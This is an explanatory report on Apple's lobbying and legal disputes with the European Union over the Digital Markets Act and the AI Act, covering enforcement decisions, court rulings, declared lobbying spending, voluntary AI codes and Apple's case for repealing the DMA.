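# Apple's lobbying on the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act

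## The EU rules that apply to Apple

Apple lobbies the European Union on two laws that govern its software. The 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms. The 2024 AI Act regulates artificial intelligence, including general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Apple opposes the DMA publicly but has said little about the AI Act. It has sued over the DMA, and in September 2025 it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to repeal it. In June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for keeping its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU.

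The content of the two laws may explain part of the difference. The DMA governs how Apple earns money from apps and what it must share with rivals, and the Commission has already fined Apple €500 million under it. The AI Act mostly requires documentation from a company in Apple's position, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026.

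### How the Digital Markets Act works

The DMA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2022), imposes a fixed list of duties on companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, meaning that businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. These duties apply without proof of harm, whereas competition authorities usually have to show that a company has harmed a market before they can order it to change. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion (or has EU turnover of €7.5 billion a year) and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can try to rebut this presumption.

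The European Commission designates particular "core platform services" rather than a whole company. It designated Apple's App Store, iPhone operating system iOS and web browser Safari on 5 September 2023, and the duties took effect on 7 March 2024. It added the iPad's operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024. Apple successfully argued against the designation of its messaging service, iMessage. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives iMessage as an example of a service that was not designated because the company provided good enough evidence.

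The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated infringements. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. As a last resort, it can order a company that systematically breaches the rules to sell part of its business.

Apple's dispute with the DMA centres on four obligations. One of these, Article 5(4), concerns "steering". An app developer who has found a customer through the App Store must be free to tell that customer about offers elsewhere and to conclude the sale there. The text of the law reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* says developers may "communicate and promote offers, including under different conditions", and the gatekeeper must allow this "free of charge". The ban on charging matters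 greatly to Apple because its business model depends on a commission on digital sales.

Article 6(3) requires Apple to let users easily remove any app, except one that is essential to the operating system or device and that no outside company could technically offer as a standalone app. Apple must also let users change default settings that direct them to its products, and a designated browser must show them a list of alternatives when they first use it.

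Under Article 6(4), Apple must allow and technically enable people to install and use third-party apps and app stores, and let them get these without going through the App Store. Apple may take measures to stop such software from endangering the integrity of the hardware or operating system, if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate and Apple justifies them. It may also offer settings that help users protect their security.

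The interoperability obligation, Article 6(7), reaches furthest into Apple's products. Apple must give other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services and devices use. If an Apple Watch can show and answer an iPhone's notifications, a rival's watch must be able to do so too. Again, Apple may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which it must justify, to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features it provides. This exception covers integrity but does not mention privacy, so Apple has to argue either that a privacy risk is also an integrity risk or that another law prevents it from complying.

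Article 6(7) also lets rivals claim access to features controlled through a virtual assistant, if the Commission has designated it. The DMA's definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)842*, covers software that processes spoken, written or other requests and on that basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Siri fits this description fairly well, but the Commission has not designated it. Companies with rival assistants must therefore base their claims on iOS and iPadOS. They can request access to the functions of the iPhone's operating system that Siri uses. In the Commission's view, set out in its Q&A, existing DMA duties already apply to AI embedded in a designated service.

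The Commission has two main ways to enforce these obligations. In a non-compliance decision, it finds after an investigation that a gatekeeper has broken an obligation, orders the company to stop, and may fine it. In a specification decision, it sets out the concrete steps the company must take to meet an obligation, without ruling on whether the company has complied. The Commission normally does this within six months and after a public consultation. The measures are binding, but the decision carries no fine.

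### Apple's enforcement history

Apple began to adapt before the duties took effect. In January 2024 it announced that it would allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. The new business terms it attached included a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). The developer of a popular free app could owe this fee without earning any money from the app, and so had a reason to stay on the old terms.

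The following month Apple said that it would remove home-screen web apps (websites that a user can save to the phone and open like apps) from iPhones in the EU. It said that the DMA's requirement to support other companies' browser engines created security and privacy problems. Less than three weeks later, on 1 March 2024, it dropped the plan after discussions with the Commission. The Commission maintains that the DMA neither required nor justified the removal. This was an early instance of Apple citing the DMA as its reason for taking a feature away from European users.

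On 19 September 2024 the Commission opened two specification proceedings under Article 6(7), and it adopted both decisions in March 2025. The first covers nine iOS features that headphones, watches and other connected devices rely on. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out deadlines: automatic Wi-Fi connection by the end of 2025, notifications on rival smartwatches by 1 June 2026, alternatives to Apple's AirPlay media casting by the end of 2026, and the last part of automatic audio switching by 1 June 2027. When Apple gives its own devices a new function within any of the nine features, it must make that function available to others as soon as it becomes available to Apple.

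The second decision governs how Apple handles requests for access to any other feature of iOS or iPadOS. Apple has 20 working days to judge whether a request is eligible and 40 to send a project plan. Development may then take 6, 12 or 18 months depending on difficulty, but the whole process may take no more than 24 months. Developers can appeal a refusal inside Apple and then go to an independent conciliator. Apple must report every rejection to the Commission.

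The Commission first penalised Apple under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, when it found that the company's restrictions on steering breached Article 5(4), fined it €500 million and ordered it to remove the restrictions. According to SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act*, the amount reflected the gravity and duration of the breach. The fine was roughly 1.5% of the legal maximum, which is 10% of worldwide annual sales. Apple's sales were about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so the maximum was about $39 billion.

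In the same month, the Commission closed a separate case on defaults under Article 6(3) without a fine, after Apple redesigned its browser choice screen and let users delete more of its own apps and change more default settings. It also issued preliminary findings against Apple under Article 6(4), on app distribution outside the App Store. The Commission reasoned that the Core Technology Fee and overly strict conditions discouraged developers from using the alternatives that the law entitles them to.

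Apple challenged the fine and the two specification decisions in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. It appealed the fine on 7 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple appeals €500M EU fine over App Store policies* (2025). It argues that the specification decisions exceeded the Commission's powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025).

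An older set of cases, over the designation itself, ended first. The General Court of the European Union dismissed all of them on 8 July 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). Apple had asked the court to annul the designation of iOS to the extent that it made Article 6(7) apply, arguing that the article is disproportionate and violates the right to property. The court did not examine that argument. Under EU procedure, a company can challenge a general rule in this way only if the decision it is contesting rests on the rule or has a direct legal connection with it, and the designation rested on Article 3 of the DMA. The judges added that Apple could raise the same objection in an action against a specification decision.

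Apple also lost on the App Store. It had argued that it runs five separate stores, for iPhones, iPads, watches, Macs and televisions, and that only the iPhone store was large enough to be designated. The court held that the five form one service because they all serve the same purpose, connecting developers with users. It found nothing to review on iMessage, since the Commission had imposed no duties on Apple for that service.

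The Free Software Foundation Europe, which had intervened in the case against Apple, titled its account *How Apple's attack on interoperability failed* (2026). Apple did lose this lawsuit, but it is too early to say that its challenge to the interoperability obligation has failed. TechCentral.ie noted in July 2026 that the same court was still due to rule in cases on interoperability. Apple can get a ruling in those cases on whether Article 6(7) is lawful. It could also appeal the July judgment to the Court of Justice, on points of law only, within two months and ten days of notification.

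Apple and the Commission negotiated their dispute over money. On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a single set of business terms for every developer distributing apps in the EU, to take effect on 1 October. It also said that its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution were resolved. A 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store replaces the fee per installation. Inside the store, the standard rate is 26% with Apple's own payment system, 20% with another payment system and 15% when the app links out to a website. Smaller developers and some others pay less. Apple still checks every iPhone app distributed outside its store for basic functionality and serious threats, a process it calls Notarization.

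In a statement carried by 9to5Mac, a Commission spokesperson welcomed the terms and linked them to the April 2025 steering decision and the preliminary findings on distribution. Xinhua reported that the Commission would still monitor how Apple applied the terms. Apple's announcement did not mention the €500 million fine or the appeal against it.

*Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer days later, is more critical. It objects that the Commission imposed no periodic penalties while Apple remained out of compliance, and then settled the meaning of the law in private, without a decision that developers could contest in court. It also argues that the new charge for linking out merely relabels old fees that Article 5(4) does not permit. The objection about procedure seems strong. The analysis is less convincing when it treats the 26% rate as an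 increase from about 20%, because only developers who had opted into Apple's newer EU terms paid the lower rate. Those who had stayed on the old terms paid a standard 30%, so their rate fell.

### The AI Act and the Transparency Register

The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main question for Apple is whether it is the provider of a model or only builds on someone else's. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

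Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. A model small enough to run on a phone would fall far below the computing threshold, but a large one in a data centre might exceed it.

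Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55. Apple was not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must prove compliance by other means.

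Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed many of the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

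According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, an amendment that could matter to Apple gives the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. If Apple built an assistant on its own model, the AI Office in Brussels would therefore oversee it, rather than national authorities.

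Some of the evidence about how Apple tries to shape these laws comes from the EU's Transparency Register, a public database. Companies, associations and consultancies that seek to influence EU policy use it to declare whom they represent and which laws they track. A company lobbying on its own behalf must also report its estimated yearly lobbying costs and the number of people who do the work. It cannot meet commissioners or their senior staff unless it is registered.

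## Lobbying spending, meetings and Apple's record on the AI Act

In May 2026 Apple's entry in the Transparency Register listed lobbying costs of at least €8 million a year. The figure appears in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, and a Brussels counterpart, Corporate Europe Observatory. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Microsoft €7 million.

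The two groups had published a study of the whole technology sector in October 2025. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Apple and Microsoft each declared €7 million at the time, behind Meta's €10 million. *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings* (9to5Mac, 2025) gives the same €7 million figure for Amazon. The sector declared €151 million a year in total, up from €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

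### How Apple's spending grew

Press reports on the October 2025 study gave different but accurate descriptions of the trend in Apple's spending because they started from different years. MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025) said the spending had nearly doubled since 2021, while AppleInsider (2025) wrote that Apple had "only slightly increased" it.

| Period or date of register entry | Apple's declared spending | Source |
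|---|---|---|
| Register on 11 May 2020 | about €2 million | LobbyControl |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | €3.5 to €3.75 million | LobbyFacts' *Apple Inc* |
| October 2020 to September 2021 | €6.5 to €7 million | Warwick (2022), in *Apple almost doubles EU lobbying spend to $7M* |
| 2022 | €7 million | Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) |
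| Study of October 2025 | €7 million | 9to5Mac |
| Register on 11 May 2026 | €8 million | LobbyControl |

Apple's lobbying spending jumped in the year to September 2021, so reports find a doubling if they compare today's spending with the filing before the jump, and little change if they start later. The first row follows from LobbyControl's statement that Apple's budget has grown by €6 million since 2020. It is lower than the second row, probably because Apple had not yet filed for that financial year in May 2020. On these figures, at least three-quarters of the €6 million increase had happened by September 2021.

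The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, so the jump coincided with the start of the legislative debate over both. Apple's filing for that year listed the DMA, its companion law the Digital Services Act (which covers illegal and harmful content online) and privacy rules among its main targets, according to Warwick. It also listed proposals on batteries, packaging and the detection of child sexual abuse material. Apple did not have to divide the total among them, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on the DMA.

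Apple's lobbying in 2021 included a September dinner in Brussels that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held in partnership with the company. Jane Horvath, then Apple's chief privacy officer, attended. The stated purpose was to discuss what the EU's plans for platforms meant for privacy and security, and Apple still cites both in arguing against the DMA.

It is less clear how much Apple's lobbying staff has grown. LobbyFacts, a database run by the two campaign groups, recorded nine Apple lobbyists in 2019–20, equivalent to 4.5 full-time staff. LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies*, which uses data from 2021 to 2023, lists the full-time equivalent as 7.4 for Apple, 17.1 for Meta and 11 for Amazon.

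Apple was the only large American technology company in that overview to declare more for lobbying in the EU (€7 million) than in the United States (about €5.9 million). Amazon declared more than six times as much in the United States as in the EU. The two disclosure systems count costs differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that Brussels was unusually important to Apple.

Apple's lobbying budget also covers far more than the AI Act and the DMA. Its older register entry listed more than 20 interests, including AI, the DMA, copyright, tax, trade, health and environmental policy.

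### Meetings with officials and politicians

Apple had 29 meetings with senior Commission staff and 47 with members of the European Parliament between January and June 2025, according to 9to5Mac's report on the October 2025 study. This table shows those numbers alongside the companies' declared spending at the time.

| Company | Declared spending | Commission meetings | Parliament meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
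| Amazon | €7 million | 43 | 49 |
| Meta | €10 million | 27 | 63 |
| Google | €4.5 million | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | €7 million | 29 | 47 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | 36 | 34 |

Google had more meetings than Apple although it declared far less spending, so a bigger budget does not reliably bring more access. Access does not guarantee a favourable decision either, as the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025, in the middle of this period. That fine equals more than 60 years of Apple's lobbying spending at €8 million a year.

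The study counted 146 Commission meetings in total, but the five companies' figures add up to 170, so some meetings must have included more than one of them. According to AppleInsider, artificial intelligence came up in 58 of the 146 and the DMA in 16. These totals don't show that Apple spent the spring of 2025 lobbying on AI, because all 29 of its meetings could be among the 88 that did not concern AI.

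Apple's contacts with the Commission seem to have become more frequent since 2021, when Warwick counted 15 meetings in the whole year. Until December 2024, only commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*, more than 1,400 Commission officials must now do so. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from meetings that would previously have gone unrecorded.

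### What the records leave out

Companies report their estimated costs in bands, and the campaign groups count the lower end of each. Apple's spending rose from €7 million to €8 million by this count, but the real increase could be somewhat more or less than €1 million. The register is voluntary, and the EU cannot fine a company for a false entry.

LobbyControl argues that under-reporting is a serious problem. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff obtained corrections worth €47.7 million, but only €2.45 million of this was increases. The rest came from organisations that had declared too much or whose entries disappeared. The corrections therefore give little reason to assume that Apple spends much more than it declares, and LobbyControl does not name Apple among its examples of doubtful entries.

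A larger gap comes from what the register counts as lobbying. The agreement between the EU institutions that governs the register exempts submissions a company makes as a party to a legal or administrative procedure. This excludes Apple's court cases against the Commission and probably much of its work on the two specification decisions, which may help explain why Apple's declared budget barely moved while its conflict with the Commission grew. The spending figures may also leave out discussions about how Apple should comply with the DMA, which give it a chance to argue about what the law means.

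Apple also lobbies through trade associations, which have their own register entries and speak for many members at once. Apple belongs to all but one of the 15 largest technology organisations that lobby the EU, according to 9to5Mac. It is a member of CCIA Europe, which mainly represents large American technology companies. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025, which included the changes to the AI Act, closely matched demands from CCIA and similar groups. It is not clear from this which demands Apple supported within those groups. Apple also spent €2.3 million on lobbying consultancies, AppleInsider reported, about a third of its declared budget at the time.

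Companies also lobby on EU law in national capitals, because national governments vote on it. The German parliament's lobbying register requires companies to describe what they want. The German Bundestag's *Apple Inc* (2026) shows that Apple spent between €280,001 and €290,000 on lobbying in Germany in the year to September 2025. It also lists 15 policy projects, several of which concern EU laws.

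### What Apple has said about the AI Act

One of those projects mentions the AI Act. Apple wants EU digital policy to concentrate on correctly implementing the many new rules, including the AI Act, the DMA, the Digital Services Act and two others. It also asks the EU to protect privacy and prevent further fragmentation of the single market. Apple first registered this position on 28 June 2024, according to the German Bundestag's *Fokus der EU-Digitalpolitik auf Implementierung, Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und Datenschutz* (2026), and it was still registered in July 2026.

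Apple's general call for correct implementation is weak evidence that it supports the AI Act, because the same sentence covers the DMA. In December 2025 Apple added a separate project to the register, recorded in the German Bundestag's *Digital Markets Act (DMA) Konsultation zum review* (2026), which calls for the DMA to be fundamentally reformed or replaced, and it left the older sentence in place. The entries do show that Apple chose to single out the DMA for a detailed attack. Apple attached position papers to some of its other German projects, but none to the one that mentions the AI Act.

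Meta has campaigned much more openly than Apple. In September 2024 it coordinated a public letter under the name "EU needs AI", and in a paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU it called for a "complete overhaul of Europe's digital rulebook", according to LobbyControl. The group's account of tech companies' lobbying against the EU's AI and data rules describes no comparable campaign by Apple.

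### The voluntary commitments Apple has not joined

In September 2024, the Commission announced the first signatories of its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies promised to start applying parts of the AI Act before they had to. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them, but Apple and Meta were not.

Apple was willing to make some voluntary commitments on AI. On 26 July 2024, two months earlier, it signed up to those that US President Joe Biden had obtained from other AI developers, according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge*. They included testing models for safety, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. The Pact prepared companies for binding European rules, while the US had no comparable law. Timing may also have mattered, because Apple had not yet released Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, when the Pact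 began.

Apple then stayed out of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed by 1 August 2025. Companies can sign at any time, but Apple was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It is not known to have given a reason.

Two other companies made their objections clearer. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it said went beyond the AI Act, according to PPC Land. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright.

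CCIA Europe criticised the Code within a day of its publication and called the burden on AI providers disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Apple is a member, but so are Amazon and Google, which signed, and Meta, which refused, so the association's statement is weak evidence of what any one member thought. Although Google signed, it warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

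A second code under the AI Act, published in 2026, covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, which became a legal duty on 2 August that year. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, but not Apple. Meta's signature is consistent with the view that it had specific complaints about the first code. Apple may have signed neither code because it prefers to deal with regulators on its own, dislikes extra commitments in general, or saw little benefit in signing, but the lists of signatories don't show which.

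A company that does not sign the Code must report its compliance measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, according to the European Commission. It might do this with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. By not signing, Apple keeps more freedom to choose its methods but may have to answer more questions, mostly out of public view.

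### Whether the duties cover Apple's own models

This matters only if Apple itself provides a general-purpose model. Apple trains its own "foundation models", the large general models behind Apple Intelligence. The AI Act treats a company that builds its own model into its own product as having placed the model on the market, so Apple can come under the law without selling its models separately.

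The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A common rule of thumb puts the training cost at six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Apple's model for phones has about three billion parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens:

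6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>23</sup>

Developers now often train small models on more text than that, and the model that Apple runs in its data centres is larger. Apple is therefore probably a provider under Article 53 for at least one of its own models. It may not be the provider of a model it adapts from another developer's. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

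Apple has published some of the information that Article 53 concerns. In an account of its foundation models, Apple (2025) listed its training sources as material licensed from publishers, public or open-source datasets, and web pages collected by its crawler, Applebot. It said that it does not train on users' private data and that publishers can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should avoid. Following robots.txt is also one of the measures in the copyright chapter of the Code, which Apple has not signed.

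A separate Apple page on the datasets behind its generative AI covers copyright, licensing and personal information. Its headings resemble the disclosures listed in AB 2013, a Californian law on training data, which suggests that Apple wrote the page mainly to comply with that law. A general description like this would not be enough in the EU. The European Commission says providers must publish their summary of training content using its template, which covers details such as the websites they scraped most heavily.

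Many providers have been slow to do this. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) found 80 public summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. The template is a legal requirement, so Apple has to use it for any model that Article 53 covers, whether or not it signs the Code. For its older models, the deadline is August 2027.

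## Apple's written case for repealing the Digital Markets Act

Apple (2025) made its fullest argument against the DMA in a 24-page response, dated 24 September 2025, to the Commission's consultation on the law's first review. In it, Apple accuses the Commission of having "weaponized" the law and asks for its repeal. Apple is milder in the accompanying public statement, *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), where it credits regulators with good intentions and urges them to "take a closer look" at the law's effects.

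### What Apple asked for

Apple wants to replace the DMA with new legislation but does not describe what the new law would contain. Failing that, it wants the EU to repeal or rewrite the four obligations at the centre of its dispute with the Commission. It is inconsistent about Article 6(4), which opens the iPhone to outside apps and app stores. It asks for repeal in one passage, but in its detailed proposal it would accept rival app stores and drop only the duty to allow downloads from developers' websites. On steering, it would settle for a rule that lets developers tell customers about outside offers and lets Apple charge for its services.

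Apple also wants an independent agency to take over enforcement from the Commission. The agency would have to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies. Apple also asks for a proportionality test for every obligation, which would weigh users' security and privacy and gatekeepers' property rights against the benefits of access. The test would require the regulator to justify access, whereas Apple currently has to justify any limits it puts on interoperability.

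Apple also wants to stop gatekeepers with their own platforms from making interoperability requests. This is one of its stronger proposals, since the law exists to help challengers, and Meta and Google hardly need that help. iPhone owners who buy those companies' devices would lose out.

Apple asks for a formal commitments procedure like the one in ordinary EU competition law. A company under investigation could offer binding changes, and the Commission would close the case without a fine or a finding that the company broke the law. Apple complains that without this procedure, it can make every change the Commission wants and still have no assurance that the case will end.

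### Privacy and security

Apple's most concrete argument concerns notifications, which can contain private messages and medical alerts. Apple says the specification decision on connected devices prevents it from guaranteeing that a notification stays encrypted between the sender's server and the device that displays it. In its account, iOS must decrypt the notification and pass it to the watch maker's companion app, and the watch maker could then copy the contents for advertising. This could expose messages from people who, unlike the watch's owner, did not choose to connect it to the phone.

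Apple's second example is Wi-Fi data, which its two documents describe differently. In the public statement, Apple says companies have requested the history of networks a user has joined, which could reveal a visit to a fertility clinic or a courthouse. In the response, Apple says the Commission has forced it to let companies collect a full history of users' Wi-Fi passwords.

According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the decision gives device makers access to features such as displaying notifications on smartwatches. A watch must receive a message to display it, and a device needs Wi-Fi passwords to join networks automatically, as the Wi-Fi measure allows. Apple is right that sensitive data would leave its control, but the data would go to a device the user had chosen to connect, and EU data protection law limits what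 the manufacturer may do with it.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should prevent misuse. Apple wants to restrict access beforehand, while the Commission relies more on other companies obeying the law. Apple's method protects users better against a dishonest manufacturer, because a fine cannot make leaked messages private again. It also lets Apple, which sells its own watches and headphones, decide which rivals get access.

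Another of Apple's examples is weaker. In 2020 it built a tool that let health apps record which phones had been nearby, so that they could warn people of exposure to COVID-19. The Commission has refused to let Apple restrict features to particular uses, and Apple argues that applying this position consistently would open such a tool to social networks and advertisers. But Apple also says that it kept the tool from its other product teams. Article 6(7) covers features available to Apple's own services and devices, so it might not apply to this tool.

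The Commission has not fully answered the privacy argument. The interoperability chapter of its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the detailed analysis behind the review, acknowledges gatekeepers' concerns about security and privacy but does not discuss the encryption of notifications. The document lists improved notifications among the functions that Apple had opened to other companies' devices by December 2025.

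### Features that reach Europe late

Leaving aside Apple Intelligence, Apple named six features that it was withholding from the EU in September 2025:

- Live Translation with AirPods, which translates conversations through Apple's earphones
- iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their phone from a Mac
- SharePlay Screen Sharing
- the display of an iPhone's Live Activities, such as the progress of a delivery, on a MacBook
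- Visited Places in Apple Maps
- Preferred Routes in Apple Maps

Apple says the Commission expects it to open a new function to rivals on the day it launches the function itself, and that the Commission refused its offer to launch first and give others access later. Apple argues that European customers therefore have to wait while it does engineering work for its competitors' customers, even if few of those customers want the feature. For Visited Places and Preferred Routes, Apple says it has found no way to share them without exposing users' locations.

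Apple's offer could give it a valuable head start over competitors. If Apple could launch first each year, rival earphones might always lack the newest functions, which are often the ones that persuade people to buy. A short, fixed delay would harm competitors less than an open-ended one, but Apple does not propose a deadline in its response.

Live Translation is the most useful test of Apple's case because Apple did eventually release it in the EU. In September 2025, Apple blocked the feature for people who were in the EU and whose Apple account was also registered there, according to terms quoted in Table.Media's *Digital Markets Act* (2025). Apple released it in the EU that December, about three months after its launch elsewhere. The delay fits Apple's claim that it needed time for extra engineering, but the release shows that Apple could solve the problem without any change to the law.

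iPhone Mirroring supports Apple's case better. Apple launched it elsewhere in September 2024 and had still not brought it to the EU a year later. Apple said it had found no secure way to make the feature work with other companies' devices.

None of the six is named among the nine features in the specification decision. Apple says the Commission told it not to release functions in the EU until it could open them to others, and that releasing them sooner risked a fine. Apple could have asked the Commission to open a specification proceeding to settle what the law required for a given feature. The Commission says no gatekeeper had asked for one by April 2026, despite their complaints about unclear rules. A proceeding normally takes six months, so it would have suited iPhone Mirroring better than a feature due out within weeks.

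### Whether enforcement singles out Apple

Apple said that five of the eight DMA investigations opened by September 2025 concerned Apple. This is correct if specification proceedings count as investigations. These figures had changed by 28 April 2026, when the European Commission published its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*.

| Company | Proceedings opened by September 2025 | Proceedings opened by April 2026 |
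|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5 | 5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

The Commission had also begun investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services. Apple's claim that it had faced more cases than all other companies combined was therefore true when Apple made it, but out of date within months.

Apple's complaint about speed is better supported. The Commission opened steering cases against Apple and Alphabet on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple 13 months later, but the case against Alphabet was still open in April 2026. Apple's fine was also larger than Meta's, which was €200 million for breaching a different obligation. These differences don't prove bias, because they could reflect the facts of each case.

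Some of the imbalance comes from how Apple runs the iPhone. Alphabet and Microsoft told the Commission that people could already install apps from outside their stores before the DMA applied. Apple did not allow this on the iPhone, so the same rule required a much bigger change from Apple.

Apple also claims that the Commission has used the DMA "to exclusively target American companies". Apple contradicts this later in the same response, where it counts seven gatekeepers, five of them American and one European. The seventh is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. However, the European company, Booking.com, has an American parent, which supports Apple's broader point.

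Apple objects that Samsung sells more smartphones in Europe but is not regulated. The interoperability obligation applies to the provider of the operating system, which for Samsung's Android phones is Google. Apple's stronger objection is that Samsung can connect its own watches and earphones closely to its phones without having to offer rivals the same access.

The Commission has also accepted Apple's arguments against designation more than once. It did not designate iMessage. After reviewing Apple's arguments, it decided not to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps either, though both had met the size thresholds (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). Across all companies, the Commission had received 15 such challenges by April 2026. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further.

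Apple also complains that the Commission keeps changing its interpretation of the law. It says officials changed their requirements after more than 200 meetings with the company about compliance. The lobbying records appear to leave out much of this contact.

### Intellectual property and the incentive to innovate

Apple's economic argument is that companies invest in new features partly to set their products apart. If competitors, some of them as large as Apple, can use a feature for free on the day it launches, the return on inventing it falls. Apple adds that the Commission has suggested that Apple disclose planned features to competitors months or years before launch. Over time, Apple might develop fewer features or keep more of them out of Europe.

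The strength of this argument depends on how much rivals receive. A rival watchmaker still has to design its own watch and write its own software, so Apple keeps much of what makes its products distinctive. The Commission also expects competition to push Apple to innovate more. Neither side has measured the effect on innovation, and Apple's response contains no figures on its research spending or cancelled projects.

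Apple exaggerates when it says that the Commission makes it grant "any request" from competitors. Apple received 102 interoperability requests between 9 May and 31 December 2025. According to the European Commission, Apple's compliance report of March 2026 showed that it had released solutions for 22 requests. Many of the others may still have been in progress, since the process can take up to two years. One result was a tool that lets other companies' alarm clock apps work without keeping the phone's screen on all night.

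Developers complain of the opposite problem. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which has sided with the Commission in court, found that Apple still had broad discretion over requests and that access was slow, costly and uncertain, according to MLex's *Apple falls short on DMA interoperability rules, software industry’s report says* (2026).

Apple also objects on legal grounds, arguing that compulsory free access unlawfully interferes with its property, whatever the effect on innovation. The General Court left this argument undecided in July 2026.

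### What Apple said about AI

Apple discusses AI only briefly in the response. It warns that some products and features may never reach the EU, "especially in fast-moving areas like artificial intelligence". It also asks the Commission to hold off on enforcement, arguing that its AI technology is at an early stage and that any concerns about how it interacts with the App Store or iOS are "purely speculative".

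Early rules can fit a new technology badly. But if the Commission waited until Apple's assistant was well established, rivals might already have lost the chance to compete on equal terms, and the DMA exists to prevent that kind of delay. Apple also weakens its request by complaining that Samsung can compete in AI without regulation. If phone makers already compete seriously in AI, access to the phone's functions matters now.

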